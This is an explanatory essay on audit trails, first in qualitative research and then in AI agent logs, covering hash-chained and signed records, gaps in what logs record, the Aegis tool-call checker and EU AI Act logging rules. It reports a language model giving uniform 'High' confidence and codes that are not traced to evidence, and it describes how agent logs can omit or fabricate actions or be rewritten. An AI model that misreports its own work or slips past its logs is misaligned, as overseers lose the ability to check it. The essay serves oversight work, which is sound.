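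They also point out that in earlier studies, where many human teams analysed the same data, the analysts' stated beliefs about the hypothesis had little association with their results, so a diary of those beliefs would have been a poor guide to bias. These were statistical studies, and prior beliefs may matter more when a researcher spends a year in a school deciding what to write down. Still, testing whether an influence changes the result is better than relying on the researcher to report it.

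Reruns have practical limits. Outputs from models on a provider's servers vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so Shah's tool reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. A model on a local machine with a fixed starting number for its random choices did replay exactly. Providers also change models without notice and eventually retire them. *LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) therefore tells researchers to record the exact model version, prompts, settings and date of access, and to archive the model's unedited outputs. Once the provider retires the model, an auditor can still read those outputs but cannot rerun the analysis.

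Some actions are also unsafe to repeat. Rerunning an agent that issued a refund would issue a second refund, which is why Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools. Reading interview transcripts has no such side effects, so this problem doesn't arise in the customer example.

Reruns can also mislead by making a useless step appear to have the same effect as a decisive one. In a toy model by Mahale, an agent's run includes a step that affects nothing, followed by a retrieval *a* that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call *b* copies *a* with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns the opposite value. The outcome is *y* = ½*a* + ½*b*. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 in the original run, so *y* = 1. If the auditor redraws the retrieval and reruns the tool call, the average outcome falls to ½. If the auditor redraws the useless step and reruns everything after it, the average also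 falls to ½, because the retrieval is rerun too.

Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original random draws for all later steps. In the same run, the useless step then has no effect and the retrieval has an effect of −½. But in about one run in ten, the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval. With the same random draw it will do so again, so changing *a* from 1 to 0 changes *b* from 0 to 1, *y* stays at ½, and the retrieval, the decisive step, also shows an effect of exactly zero.

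A zero is equally uninformative if the step never changes. If the agent had merged the labels in all 50 reruns, the auditor would not have learned what happens without the merge. To find out, the auditor would have to force the agent to keep the labels apart.

Finally, repeated runs can agree and still be wrong. Lu and colleagues had a model label 23 interview transcripts twice for three topics. The two runs agreed perfectly on which transcripts mentioned each topic. But for one topic, the ethics committees that review research, the model counted 43 to 44 mentions, while the original human codebook had 33, even though the human study covered more interviews. The model's counts were also higher for the other two topics. The extra mentions may be real ones that the human coder missed, or the model may count too generously. Agreement between the runs doesn't show which explanation is right,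 so someone has to read the quotations.

Switching models is a stronger test, but Bertran and colleagues warn that models may share blind spots from their training. Gao and Xiao found that their agents tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had. If every model treats "poor value" as a complaint about price, more reruns will not show that this choice was questionable.

### Whether anyone needs the reasons

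One could argue that a complete log makes recorded reasons unnecessary, because whether a conclusion is justified depends on the data and the plausible alternatives, and the auditor can examine both. Similarly, a sum is right or wrong regardless of what the bookkeeper was thinking. Recorded reasons might even do harm if an auditor reads a fluent paragraph on why "poor value" is really about price and decides not to open the nine transcripts.

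This argument is convincing for the six missing transcripts, because the agent opened only 34 of the 40 files, whatever reason it might have given. It is much less convincing for the merge, because the data are consistent with both readings.

Gao and Xiao's results show how much can depend on such a choice. For a hypothesis about the yearly trend in an investment fund's trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year, and 95 per cent of the variation came from whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, that span was 0.25 points or less. For a hypothesis about market efficiency, two ways of computing the same statistic gave median trends of +1.6 and −0.6 per cent a year. An auditor with all the data could reproduce any of these results without finding a mistake, but could not tell which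 one answers the question unless somebody explained what the question was for.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) makes a similar case about open-ended questions outside statistics. If a model can give several defensible answers, it should show users both that the answers differ and which earlier decisions lead to each one.

An auditor can supply reasons that a complete log lacks, such as a case for measuring volume in dollars, and a conclusion can be justified even if the agent never thought of the justification. But an auditor who looks for reasons after seeing the result can find one for almost any choice. Gao and Xiao guard against this in their procedure for checking published studies. One agent lists the possible analytic choices, and another rates whether each is valid before anyone computes an estimate. A prediction that a researcher leaves with an outsider in September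 offers the same kind of protection.

So an agent needs to record its reasons when several readings are defensible, but the record can be simpler than a diary. Suppose that before counting anything, the agent had written, "Count a customer under price if a lower price would have kept them." The auditor could apply this rule to the nine disputed customers and check whether the agent had applied it to the other 25. The rule would be useful even if it did not describe the model's internal process, because the auditor would test it against the transcripts. By contrast, the auditor could not test a note that the agent had merged the labels "for clarity."

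The other solution is to report every defensible reading. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies, producing 1,755 estimates in all. Each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. When a conclusion holds under every defensible reading, the author's reason for picking one hardly matters. Several of the published conclusions did not hold under every reading, and the published texts mostly did not mention the choices most capable of overturning them.

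Even this method needs reasons at one point, because someone has to decide which readings are defensible. In three of the ten studies, the agent that rated the choices rejected the one behind the paper's main result. The researchers might well disagree, but they could contest the rating only by explaining why they made that choice.

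## What auditors found in human studies and in a language model's coding

An audit trail does little for a study until an outsider reads it, which seems to happen much less often than textbooks recommend. Carcary observed in 2009 that several methodologists had endorsed audit trails but that researchers rarely kept them. By the time of a follow-up paper, *The Research Audit Trail*, more than 600 studies had cited Carcary's article, but a study can cite it without having been audited.

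Some studies mention an audit briefly, without saying what the auditor found. *The Experiences of Nurses in Care Provision to COVID-19 Patients* reports that an external audit attested to the study's dependability and confirmability, and that advisers, supervisors and other experts evaluated each phase. Its account of rigour mentions no specific objection from any of them and doesn't say how many interviews the auditor examined.

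In *Challenges Experienced and Observed during the Implementation of Leprosy Strategies, Sidama Region*, an Ethiopian study of health workers, the researcher gave the records to "an external auditor (supervisor)". A supervisor may read more carefully than a stranger, but has usually advised on the decisions being audited. To improve confirmability, the researcher also let colleagues see the audit trail "before the trial began", which, taken literally, means before there were any findings to confirm.

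Two papers show why readers need more detail about such audits, though they can't show how common the audits are. In *Reflections and review on the audit procedure* (2018), de Kleijn and van Leeuwen reflected on their own experience with one audit procedure and reviewed studies that had used it. They ask researchers to state how the auditor and the researcher are related and what function the audit had, and to keep the audit trail documents available for review. The leprosy study gives the auditor's relationship to the researcher in a single word in brackets, and that word changes how much weight a reader should give the audit.

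### An audit with a published report

The procedure that de Kleijn and van Leeuwen reviewed comes from *Auditing quality of research in social sciences* (2008), in which Akkerman, Admiraal, Brekelmans and Oost redesigned Halpern's audit to suit exploratory studies. These studies involve many rounds of interpretation and few standard procedures, so readers often cannot tell how the researchers ensured quality.

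The auditor applies three criteria to the links between data and conclusions. A link is *visible* if the auditor can see it, and *comprehensible* if the researcher has given grounds for it. It is *acceptable* if those grounds follow the field's way of arguing and fit what the field considers known. In the example of the forty customers, the log showed that the agent had merged "poor value" into "price", so the merge was visible. It was not comprehensible, because the agent gave no reason for it. The auditor and a colleague might disagree about whether it was acceptable.

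*Audit summary*, the report of an audit that followed this procedure, is much more detailed than a sentence in a methods section. It accompanies *The generic skills learning systematic*, a Utrecht study of what university students believe they learned from a course in complex problem-solving. The researchers analysed 43 reports in which students described their learning, and developed a framework for coding them. Because the framework was new, they wanted the audit to improve it as well as check it.

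The auditor first read about the study and met the researcher, and the two agreed on the criteria, structure and focus of the audit. The researcher then handed over documents describing and justifying each step. The auditor commented on all of them, and the comments ranged from requests for clarification to suggested improvements. They discussed the suggestions before the auditor wrote the report. After a comment on a central term, the researcher changed "domain-independent skills" to "generic skills" to fit current thinking about how skills develop.

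The study passed every criterion, but the most informative part of the report describes an unsuccessful attempt to repeat the coding. The auditor and the researcher had taken "repeatable" to mean that the auditor should redo it. The researcher prepared a simplified version of the coding protocol, but it was harder to use, so the auditor went back to the original. The two made many similar decisions and many different ones. According to the report, the differences were not evidence that the coding scheme was unreliable, because the auditor was not a fully trained coder and had worked quickly.

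This explanation is reasonable, but if disagreement was just as likely with a good scheme as with a bad one, the auditor could have learned nothing from agreement either. More probably, the disagreement was weak evidence of a problem. When the auditor and the researcher discussed it, they argued about definitions, such as where "value" ended and "understanding" or "progress" began, and the researcher revised the wording. So the audit found a fault, but it did not establish how many of the original codes would change under the clearer definitions. A trained second coder could have estimated that number.

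The criteria were also easier to meet than they sound. The auditor and the researcher took the existence of an audit report as confirmation that the study was visible and comprehensible, so any study with a report met both criteria. For acceptability, they wrote a list of indicators and edited it during the audit. Two of the indicators were that the researcher had considered the auditor's points and had responded satisfactorily, but a researcher could do both and still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

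They also limited the audit to the introduction and the methods. The coding check touched on the data, but nobody set out to test the study's conclusions against the students' reports. In Lincoln and Guba's terms this was mostly a dependability audit, so "passes on all criteria" does not show that the data support the findings.

The auditor identified one limitation that the researcher could not remove. The researcher felt too close to the material and had compensated with a strict coding scheme, which left out most of what the students had written. The auditor suggested matching the students' assignment more closely to what the researchers wanted to find out, or telling students which aspects of their skills to write about, but warned that this comes close to asking students for the answers the researcher expects. Either change would require new student reports, so the advice came too late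 for this study.

In a response printed with the report, the researcher calls the audit insightful but lengthy, and at times daunting. The researcher had started with separate files and had not understood how much information an outsider needs to follow the decisions. While explaining the decisions, the researcher also found that some were less straightforward than they had seemed. A trail that makes sense to the person who kept it may be unusable by anyone else, and that person is unlikely to notice until someone else tries to use it. An agent log designed for debugging could easily have the same problem.

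### Helping and judging

The Utrecht audit was "formative", meaning the auditor helped improve the study while it was in progress. The researcher thought this allowed open discussion and improved the study in ways that ordinary feedback sessions would not have. But an auditor who proposes changes and then judges whether the researcher made them satisfactorily is partly judging their own work. Lincoln and Guba worried about this kind of co-option, which can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

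An auditor who arrives at the end of a study is more independent but can do less. Morse, Barrett and colleagues (2002), in *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research*, propose moving responsibility for rigour from external reviewers to the investigators, who can build checks into the work. An interviewer who notices a leading question in March can ask a better one in April, but an auditor who arrives in June can only point out that the March answers are doubtful.

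The disadvantage is that the interviewer may not notice. In the school study, the researcher who claimed that expectations were holding the younger siblings back would presumably have passed their own check. The two approaches catch different faults, so a careful study would use both, with one person helping during the work and another judging it at the end. Few projects would have time for both, given how long the Utrecht audit took with only one auditor. De Kleijn and van Leeuwen ask only that researchers say which kind of audit they had, which takes almost no effort and lets readers give a helper's approval less weight.

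### Trails written for readers

Carcary published the audit trail in two parts so that readers could do some of the auditor's work. The *physical* trail documents the stages of the research and the main decisions about method, and the *intellectual* trail describes how the researcher's thinking changed. Carcary's example is a doctoral study of a new student administration system at five Irish Institutes of Technology.

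The physical trail begins with conversations in which Carcary looked for a topic, and continues through the proposal, literature review and pilot interviews. Carcary then interviewed 49 people, including managers, project staff and users of the system, and let them check the transcripts. Carcary coded the transcripts, grouped the codes into categories and combined these with other documents in a long narrative. After much reflection, Carcary reduced the narrative to 15 findings and built a theory from the relationships between them.

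The intellectual trail begins with Carcary's earlier degree, which involved statistical tests of hypotheses and left Carcary preferring that kind of research. Further reading and methodology courses persuaded Carcary that surveys and numbers would not capture what had happened at the institutes. Carcary chose an adapted form of grounded theory, a method of building theory from data through constant comparison. The standard form requires researchers to start without a theory and to code in minute detail, both of which Carcary found hard to accept.

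A reader of the two trails can understand why Carcary relied mainly on interviews but cannot check any of the findings, because neither trail links a finding to a particular interview. Tracing a finding to an interview would require the coded transcripts, which Carcary organised with software but which the article does not include.

The intellectual trail is also almost entirely about research methods. Carcary comes closest to stating an expectation about the system itself in the physical trail, mentioning that the project was problematic and that, before the study began, there was a belief that the institutes were not realising the system's potential. An auditor would want to compare that belief with the 15 findings. As published, both trails describe a finished study in retrospect, which makes them examples of what the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called reconstructed logic.

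Carcary also claims that researchers who know they will have to produce an audit trail write fuller notes and question their decisions more, and thinks this is especially useful for novices. If so, a trail can improve a study even if nobody reads it. An agent log can't have this effect merely by existing, because the software keeps it whether or not the model reconsiders anything.

### The case against audit trails

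Cutcliffe and McKenna argue that audit trails exaggerate the importance of method and may do little to make findings credible. Their main argument draws on Patricia Benner's account of nursing, in which beginners follow rules while experienced nurses grasp a situation by recognising its similarity to others. They think expert qualitative researchers find the central theme in much the same way, and may be able to explain how they found it only by saying that it felt right. An auditor who insists on documented steps would then mark down the best researchers for lacking records that only novices need.

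This is a good objection to an auditor who wants to know how the researcher had the idea, but a confirmability auditor doesn't need to know that. Suppose a researcher suddenly realises that the jokes on a hospital ward are complaints about its managers. The auditor can still look for recorded jokes that fit this idea and for jokes that don't.

It is also unclear whose intuition readers should trust. Cutcliffe and McKenna are reluctant to say how much experience makes someone an expert, and they accept that some experience is bad. They cite Einstein and the mathematician John Nash, whose insights proved sound even though others could not follow how they reached them. But physicists could test Einstein's predictions and mathematicians could check Nash's proofs, so no one had to rely on either man's intuition. An interpretation of life on a ward can seldom be tested this way, which makes the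 underlying records more important.

Cutcliffe and McKenna's example of conflicting logic also supports the other side. They describe a debate about whether nurses should keep suicidal patients under close observation. Because some of these patients still die by suicide, one group concludes that nurses need better training in observation, and another that observation is the wrong kind of care. Cutcliffe and McKenna ask which argument is more logical and infer that an auditor's disagreement with a researcher proves little.

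The deaths are compatible with both explanations, and the auditor does not have to choose between them. A researcher who had only this evidence and reported either explanation as a finding would have gone beyond the data, and an auditor could say so without holding any view on how to care for suicidal patients. Auditors are well placed to catch this fault, which also occurred in the school study.

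Cutcliffe and McKenna's argument about interpretation is much harder to answer. An auditor can easily trace a finding that stays close to the participants' words, but the findings they value most go beyond those words to something no participant stated. An auditor has trouble deciding whether the data support such findings, and may therefore favour dull ones. In the school study, "teachers often mention older siblings" would pass more easily than "teachers treat a family's reputation as knowledge about the child", although the second finding is more worth knowing.

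The auditor also has less contact with the material than the researcher has. In the Utrecht audit, someone who had coded quickly disagreed with someone who knew the students' reports well, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Auditors are probably better at exposing claims the data don't support than at recognising good interpretations.

Cutcliffe and McKenna would judge a theory by its "fit and grab", meaning whether it explains, predicts and solves problems for the people it concerns. Prediction is a serious test when someone can carry it out, but grab is a poor one. The company that commissioned the customer analysis already suspected that its prices were driving customers away, so a finding that customers leave over price would have appealed to it immediately.

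The nursing researcher Tina Koch defended audit trails in a commentary printed with the article, objecting that Cutcliffe and McKenna had considered only Halpern's rules and ignored later, more flexible uses. Koch sees readers as the ultimate auditors. In Koch's approach, the researcher keeps a daily journal of decisions, ideas and emotional reactions, analyses it as data and includes it in the report, so that readers can see how an interpretation came about even if they would have reached a different one.

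Koch conceded that experts can break rules, and admitted to often being tempted to analyse data by intuition. But Koch thought that novices still need guidelines and that experts must still keep their work rigorous in some way, such as by returning each participant's story for revision.

A trail of this kind avoids the criticism of mechanical rule-following, but it is a weaker check than an audit because the researcher chooses which journal entries go into the report. Readers may find the account unconvincing, but they cannot discover an interview that contradicts it. If the documents were available for review, as De Kleijn and van Leeuwen request, at least the most determined readers could look for one.

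### A language model as the analyst

An agent or chatbot can write an account of its own analysis in seconds, with codes, quotations and confidence ratings. *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis* (Baidwan, 2026) examined how far such an account can be trusted. It was a small undergraduate project at the University of Victoria in Canada, covered one tool and was presented as a poster. Its results are suggestive at best, but specific enough for others to test.

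Baidwan used Google's NotebookLM, which retrieves passages from documents that the user uploads and bases its answers on them. Baidwan uploaded eight interviews with educators about open educational practices, which include teaching with freely shared materials, and chose these interviews because many passages in them have more than one plausible reading.

Baidwan gave NotebookLM a planned sequence of twelve prompts that tested two approaches, generating themes from the interviews and applying codes deductively. Partway through, Baidwan stopped treating the model as a collaborator and began to study it as the analyst. Baidwan logged 20 analytic decisions, recording what triggered each one, where in the sequence it occurred, why the model made it and what it changed. The reasons are the least trustworthy part of the log because NotebookLM did not show how it got from the text to a code, so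 they could come only from the model's own explanations or Baidwan's inference.

The wording of the prompts affected how the model coded. Without explicit criteria, it coded every excerpt, whatever its type, and mentioned no exclusions. When Baidwan supplied criteria, it coded only the excerpts that matched them and explained what it had excluded. Baidwan takes this as a sign that the behaviour comes from the prompt and not from a stable internal logic.

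That goes somewhat further than the evidence. Human coders also become more selective when someone gives them a codebook, and nobody concludes from this that they have no stable logic. Baidwan used a single sequence of prompts, and would have had to repeat each condition several times to separate the effect of the criteria from ordinary variation between runs. Even so, an auditor needs to see the prompt as well as the codes, because the prompt contains the rule that the model was asked to apply.

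Baidwan calls the most important result a "provenance gap". Qualitative researchers are supposed to move from the text to a code, and then to a claim. NotebookLM produced its codes before retrieving the excerpts that supported them. The excerpts fitted the codes but did not show that the model had derived the codes from them.

The order alone doesn't make a code wrong. Human researchers often look for a good quotation after settling on a theme, and the model may have used relevant passages that it did not display. But a search for passages that support a code will tend to find some, even if most of the interviews contradict it. An auditor should therefore treat the excerpts as examples and look separately for passages that contradict the code. A full agent log would show whether the software retrieved a passage before or after the model wrote the code.

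Ambiguous passages caused a different problem, because NotebookLM chose one reading without mentioning the others. It coded one passage as "philosophical motivation", although "institutional critique" fit equally well. When Baidwan asked it to reconsider, the model acknowledged the alternatives. This acknowledgement is weak evidence by itself, since a model might agree with a user who suggests another reading of almost any passage. The passage itself is better evidence, because anyone can read it and check whether both codes fit.

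Even with explicit criteria, the model still resolved ambiguities without flagging them, including in the condition where it explained its exclusions. An auditor who saw those explanations might well assume that the model had flagged its doubtful cases too. The agent in the customer analysis made a similar unflagged choice, but unlike NotebookLM, it left a record in the log, because it had written "poor value" to a file before replacing that label.

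NotebookLM also produced a coverage map, a summary of which material it had coded, that looked like a formal audit report. Baidwan could not verify the map because it had no stable markers showing where in the transcripts each item came from. The model rated its confidence as "High" throughout and gave no references for these ratings. Because the ratings never varied, an auditor could not use them for their main purpose, finding the weakest codes.

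Line numbers would fix part of this, as would Lu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool. Their test of the tool covered more transcripts but did not examine how the model handled ambiguous passages.

Baidwan concludes that language models' outputs "may perform methodological accountability without providing it". Human authors can do this too, as the one-sentence audits in published studies show. The difference is mostly in the effort required. Faking a detailed trail of codes and excerpts would have taken a researcher days, so having one used to be some evidence that somebody had done the work. A trail written by a model doesn't provide that evidence, so an auditor has to check its contents.

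### Why case reports give no detection rate

These cases show how audits can go wrong. For example, a simplified coding protocol turned out to be harder for an auditor to use than the full one, which would have been hard to predict from the written procedure. But the cases don't show how often auditors catch errors, because nobody knows how many errors the studies contained. When the Utrecht auditor and the researcher chose different codes for the same text, there was no established correct code to check them against. If an auditor reports no faults, the study may be sound, or the auditor may have missed its faults.

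The published cases are probably not typical either. Researchers who invite an auditor and publish the report are likely to be more careful than most, and they have little reason to publish an audit that went badly. To estimate how often auditors detect errors, researchers would need an experiment in which the errors are known in advance and some auditors work from the logs while others work from the output alone.

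## How complete and tamper-evident agent logs can be made

The researcher in the Utrecht audit learned only during the audit how much information an outsider needs. Engineers who build agent software can decide before the first run which fields the software records and who can change them afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what an agent log must contain. Its auditor has to find out whether an agent broke a rule and who was responsible, which is a narrower job than that of Lincoln and Guba's auditor.

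### The audit verdict

Their main example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues write the result of a defensible audit as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit (sending the email) and *c* is its context. The verdict *ν* is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the log, which gives the framework its five dimensions.

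| Dimension | Part | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | *s* | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields recorded for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | *c* | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | *ν* | Did the agent comply? | Share of rules that the log can decide |
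| Responsibility attribution | *r* | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | *σ* | Could someone have changed the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 |

Action recoverability needs two measures, one for how many actions are logged and one for how fully they are described, because an action can appear in a log without the details an auditor needs. Suppose a run contains five relevant actions and the log has entries for four. Each entry has only one of the four necessary fields, such as "database query" without the query or its result. The log covers 80 per cent of the actions but contains only 25 per cent of the necessary fields for those four.

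Context matters because the same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. For example, an agent might query a database and write an email that a policy check blocks, then reword the email and get a person's approval to send it. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell this run from one in which nothing went wrong. A log can also fail to show who was responsible. If one agent hands a task to another, which then fetches sensitive data through a third-party add-on, a log of the second agent's calls doesn't show who started the task.

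A run counts as auditable if every measure reaches a threshold chosen for that deployment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guidance on setting these thresholds. The coverage measure has a more basic problem, because it divides by the number of relevant actions that actually took place, which an auditor can't know from the log alone. Developers can calculate coverage in a test where they control what the agent does. The measures are therefore more useful for testing logging software than for judging the log of a single run.

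### How one missing field leaves a rule undecidable

The framework covers only "structural" policies, meaning rules a program can check mechanically, such as requiring approval before the agent uses a certain tool. Checking a log against such a rule gives one of three results: comply, violate, or undecidable, which Nian and colleagues write as ⊥.

In this constructed example, a rule allows the agent to send an email only if a person has approved the draft of that email. The log contains every tool call and every decision by the approver, but it has no field identifying the draft each decision was about.

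| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent submits draft A for approval |
| 14:01 | Agent submits draft B for approval |
| 14:04 | Approver accepts a draft |
| 14:05 | Approver refuses a draft |
| 14:06 | Agent sends draft B |

If the approver accepted draft B, the agent complied, but if the approver accepted draft A, the agent sent an email that a person had just refused. The log would be identical in both cases because it doesn't record which draft each decision applied to. More entries in the same format wouldn't help, but a draft identifier next to each decision would show which draft the approver accepted.

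Nian and colleagues prove more generally that the result is ⊥ whenever a field the rule requires is missing from every log entry that could help decide the rule. They say this is not a deep finding, but in practice it means that a company should write its rules before it designs its log.

The proof is slightly too strict because it treats every required field as necessary in every case. If the approver had refused both drafts, the auditor would know that the agent broke the rule even without knowing which refusal belonged to which draft. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) similarly explains that one authenticated action, together with a complete list of the permissions people granted, can contradict a claim that an agent stayed within its permissions. To support that claim, an auditor needs independent records that would have shown any violation.

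Named fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder that stores eight kinds of information about each action, including the policy check, any human approval, the exact command and its effects. They planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the policy check that had evaluated it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They chose both the failures and the queries, so a real investigation might show a smaller difference.

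### Append-only, chained and signed records

The fifth dimension, evidence integrity, has four levels. At level 0, as in an ordinary database table, anyone with sufficient access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so the software does not let anyone delete or reorder old entries, but an outsider still has to trust whoever runs the software.

At level 2, the software links the entries with hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and finding another text with the same hash should be infeasible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions from a separate machine, gives each row of the log a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and a hash computed from those two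 and the row's contents. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

Suppose the log of the forty-customer analysis works this way. In row 41 the agent files nine customers under "poor value", in row 42 it changes all nine to "price", and in row 43 it sends the report. An employee who wants to hide the merge deletes row 42. The numbering then jumps from 41 to 43, and row 43 contains the hash of a row that no longer exists. If the employee renumbers row 43 and inserts the hash of row 41, row 43's own hash no longer matches its contents. But someone with enough access can recompute that hash and those of all later rows, and the chain will then pass the check.

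To detect a rewritten chain, an outsider needs a copy of the latest hash saved before the rewrite, because the new chain won't match it. Under *aiAuthZ*, operators can deposit that hash in a public log or in storage that doesn't allow overwriting, which is called anchoring. The chain corresponds to Lincoln and Guba's bound books, and the anchor to the statement that the researcher leaves with an outsider.

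At level 3, the software also signs the records. It uses a private key to compute a signature from each record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the software signs each record on creation and then adds it to a chain. An employee without the private key could not produce a valid replacement for row 43.

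But if the company holds the key, it can sign a new version of the whole log. Nian and colleagues describe level 3 as permitting verification "without relying on the original system", which is too generous when the system's owner also controls the key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if an agent's operator also runs its append-only log, an outsider still has to trust the operator.

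Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often a verifier detected the changes.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | Batches with outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
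| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. This gap matters because the last entry in an agent log is often the self-report. The recorder closes it by sealing every hundred entries into a batch with a joint hash. Sealing does not stop an operator from showing one version of the log to an auditor and another to a regulator, because each version is internally consistent. The difference can be detected only by comparison with an outside anchor.

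These protections add little overhead. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. Anchoring 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network, once every hundred events, would cost about $2.30 at the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. But protection has to start when the run does. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log can show that nobody has changed it since the signing, but can't rule out earlier changes.

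### Missing entries and false ones

A hash chain protects whatever the software records, whether or not it is accurate. If the software records that the agent read forty transcripts when it read only thirty-four, the chain will preserve the false entry.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own harness. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The outside log's perfect score might not hold in a larger test, since an agent could act in ways that log doesn't cover. The hash chain's result is more reliable because it follows from how chains work. An action that was never logged leaves no break in the chain, and a fabricated entry gets a valid hash like any other.

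Entries can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested several processes writing to the same audit ledger at once. With two writers, 9.66 per cent of the records were lost without an error message, and with eight, 31.32 per cent were. Teams of agents that share a log could easily run into this problem. The *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids it by putting all entries through a single writer.

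Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals, because their recorder misses any action that bypasses it. They suggest running the gateway to the tools on special hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder but not impossible, and they leave the idea for future work.

A simpler check is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. In the customer analysis, the server that stores the transcripts may have its own list of the files the agent opened. If both records list the same 34 files, anyone hiding a thirty-fifth would have had to alter both. The match is much weaker evidence if the same administrator controls both records.

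Some privacy features suit an investigation of one incident better than an audit of a conclusion. The *Agent Flight Recorder* lets a company disclose three events out of a thousand and prove that they belong to the log, without revealing the rest. That is useful in a dispute about one email. But in the customer analysis, the company could disclose three interviews in which customers blame price and prove that they are genuine, and the auditor would never see the interviews in which customers blame something else.

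Similarly, *aiAuthZ* makes the contents of rows unrecoverable after a set period but keeps the rows' hashes, so the chain still passes the check. An outsider can then confirm that a decision took place and what it was, but cannot read the material it was based on. The log would be tamper-evident but would fail the first of the seven requirements, complete raw data.

### Three blocks of evidence

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the group developed. They address whether existing agent software is inadequate, whether better records are practical to keep, and whether an auditor can recover any information when the log is missing.

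Nian and colleagues report a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show that existing software falls short. The scanner reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

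This is plausible, but the findings are only a proxy for auditability. The scanner did not examine any run logs, and a project can have careless input checks and excellent logs. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. The false-positive rate for the six projects may be much lower, but the 617 findings are best read as warnings.

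There is stronger evidence on how much checking and recording slow an agent down. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's policies, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed and chained record. In a test of 1,000 calls, these steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, and raised a false alarm on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

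These figures show that software can check and record calls without noticeably slowing an agent, but not that an auditor could reach a correct verdict from the records. Aegis identifies the component that made a call, but not the whole chain of agents and people behind it.

For cases where the log is missing, Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. Someone with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for the other methods tested. At that level of accuracy, an auditor could hardly blame a particular agent for a particular sentence.

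The method also works only if developers built in the pattern beforehand. Even then, knowing which agent wrote a sentence doesn't reveal which files that agent opened or who approved its actions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot check policies or repair an altered record.

They also acknowledge that they have not fully audited a single deployed system. Their framework is a useful checklist for designers, but the evidence does not show how often auditors using it would reach the right verdict.

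### What law and guidance require

The EU AI Act's main logging rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, or monitoring its operation. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

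The records Article 12 lists are all of events or identities. The article does not require a record of why the system produced a result or why anyone accepted it, and it does not mention protecting records from alteration. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that Article 12 also does not specify which records, or whose, would settle a dispute.

Article 19, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also monitor a system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it. Neither article requires reasons to be logged. Six months could also be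 too short to check a conclusion, since a company might still be using a customer analysis to set its prices two years later.

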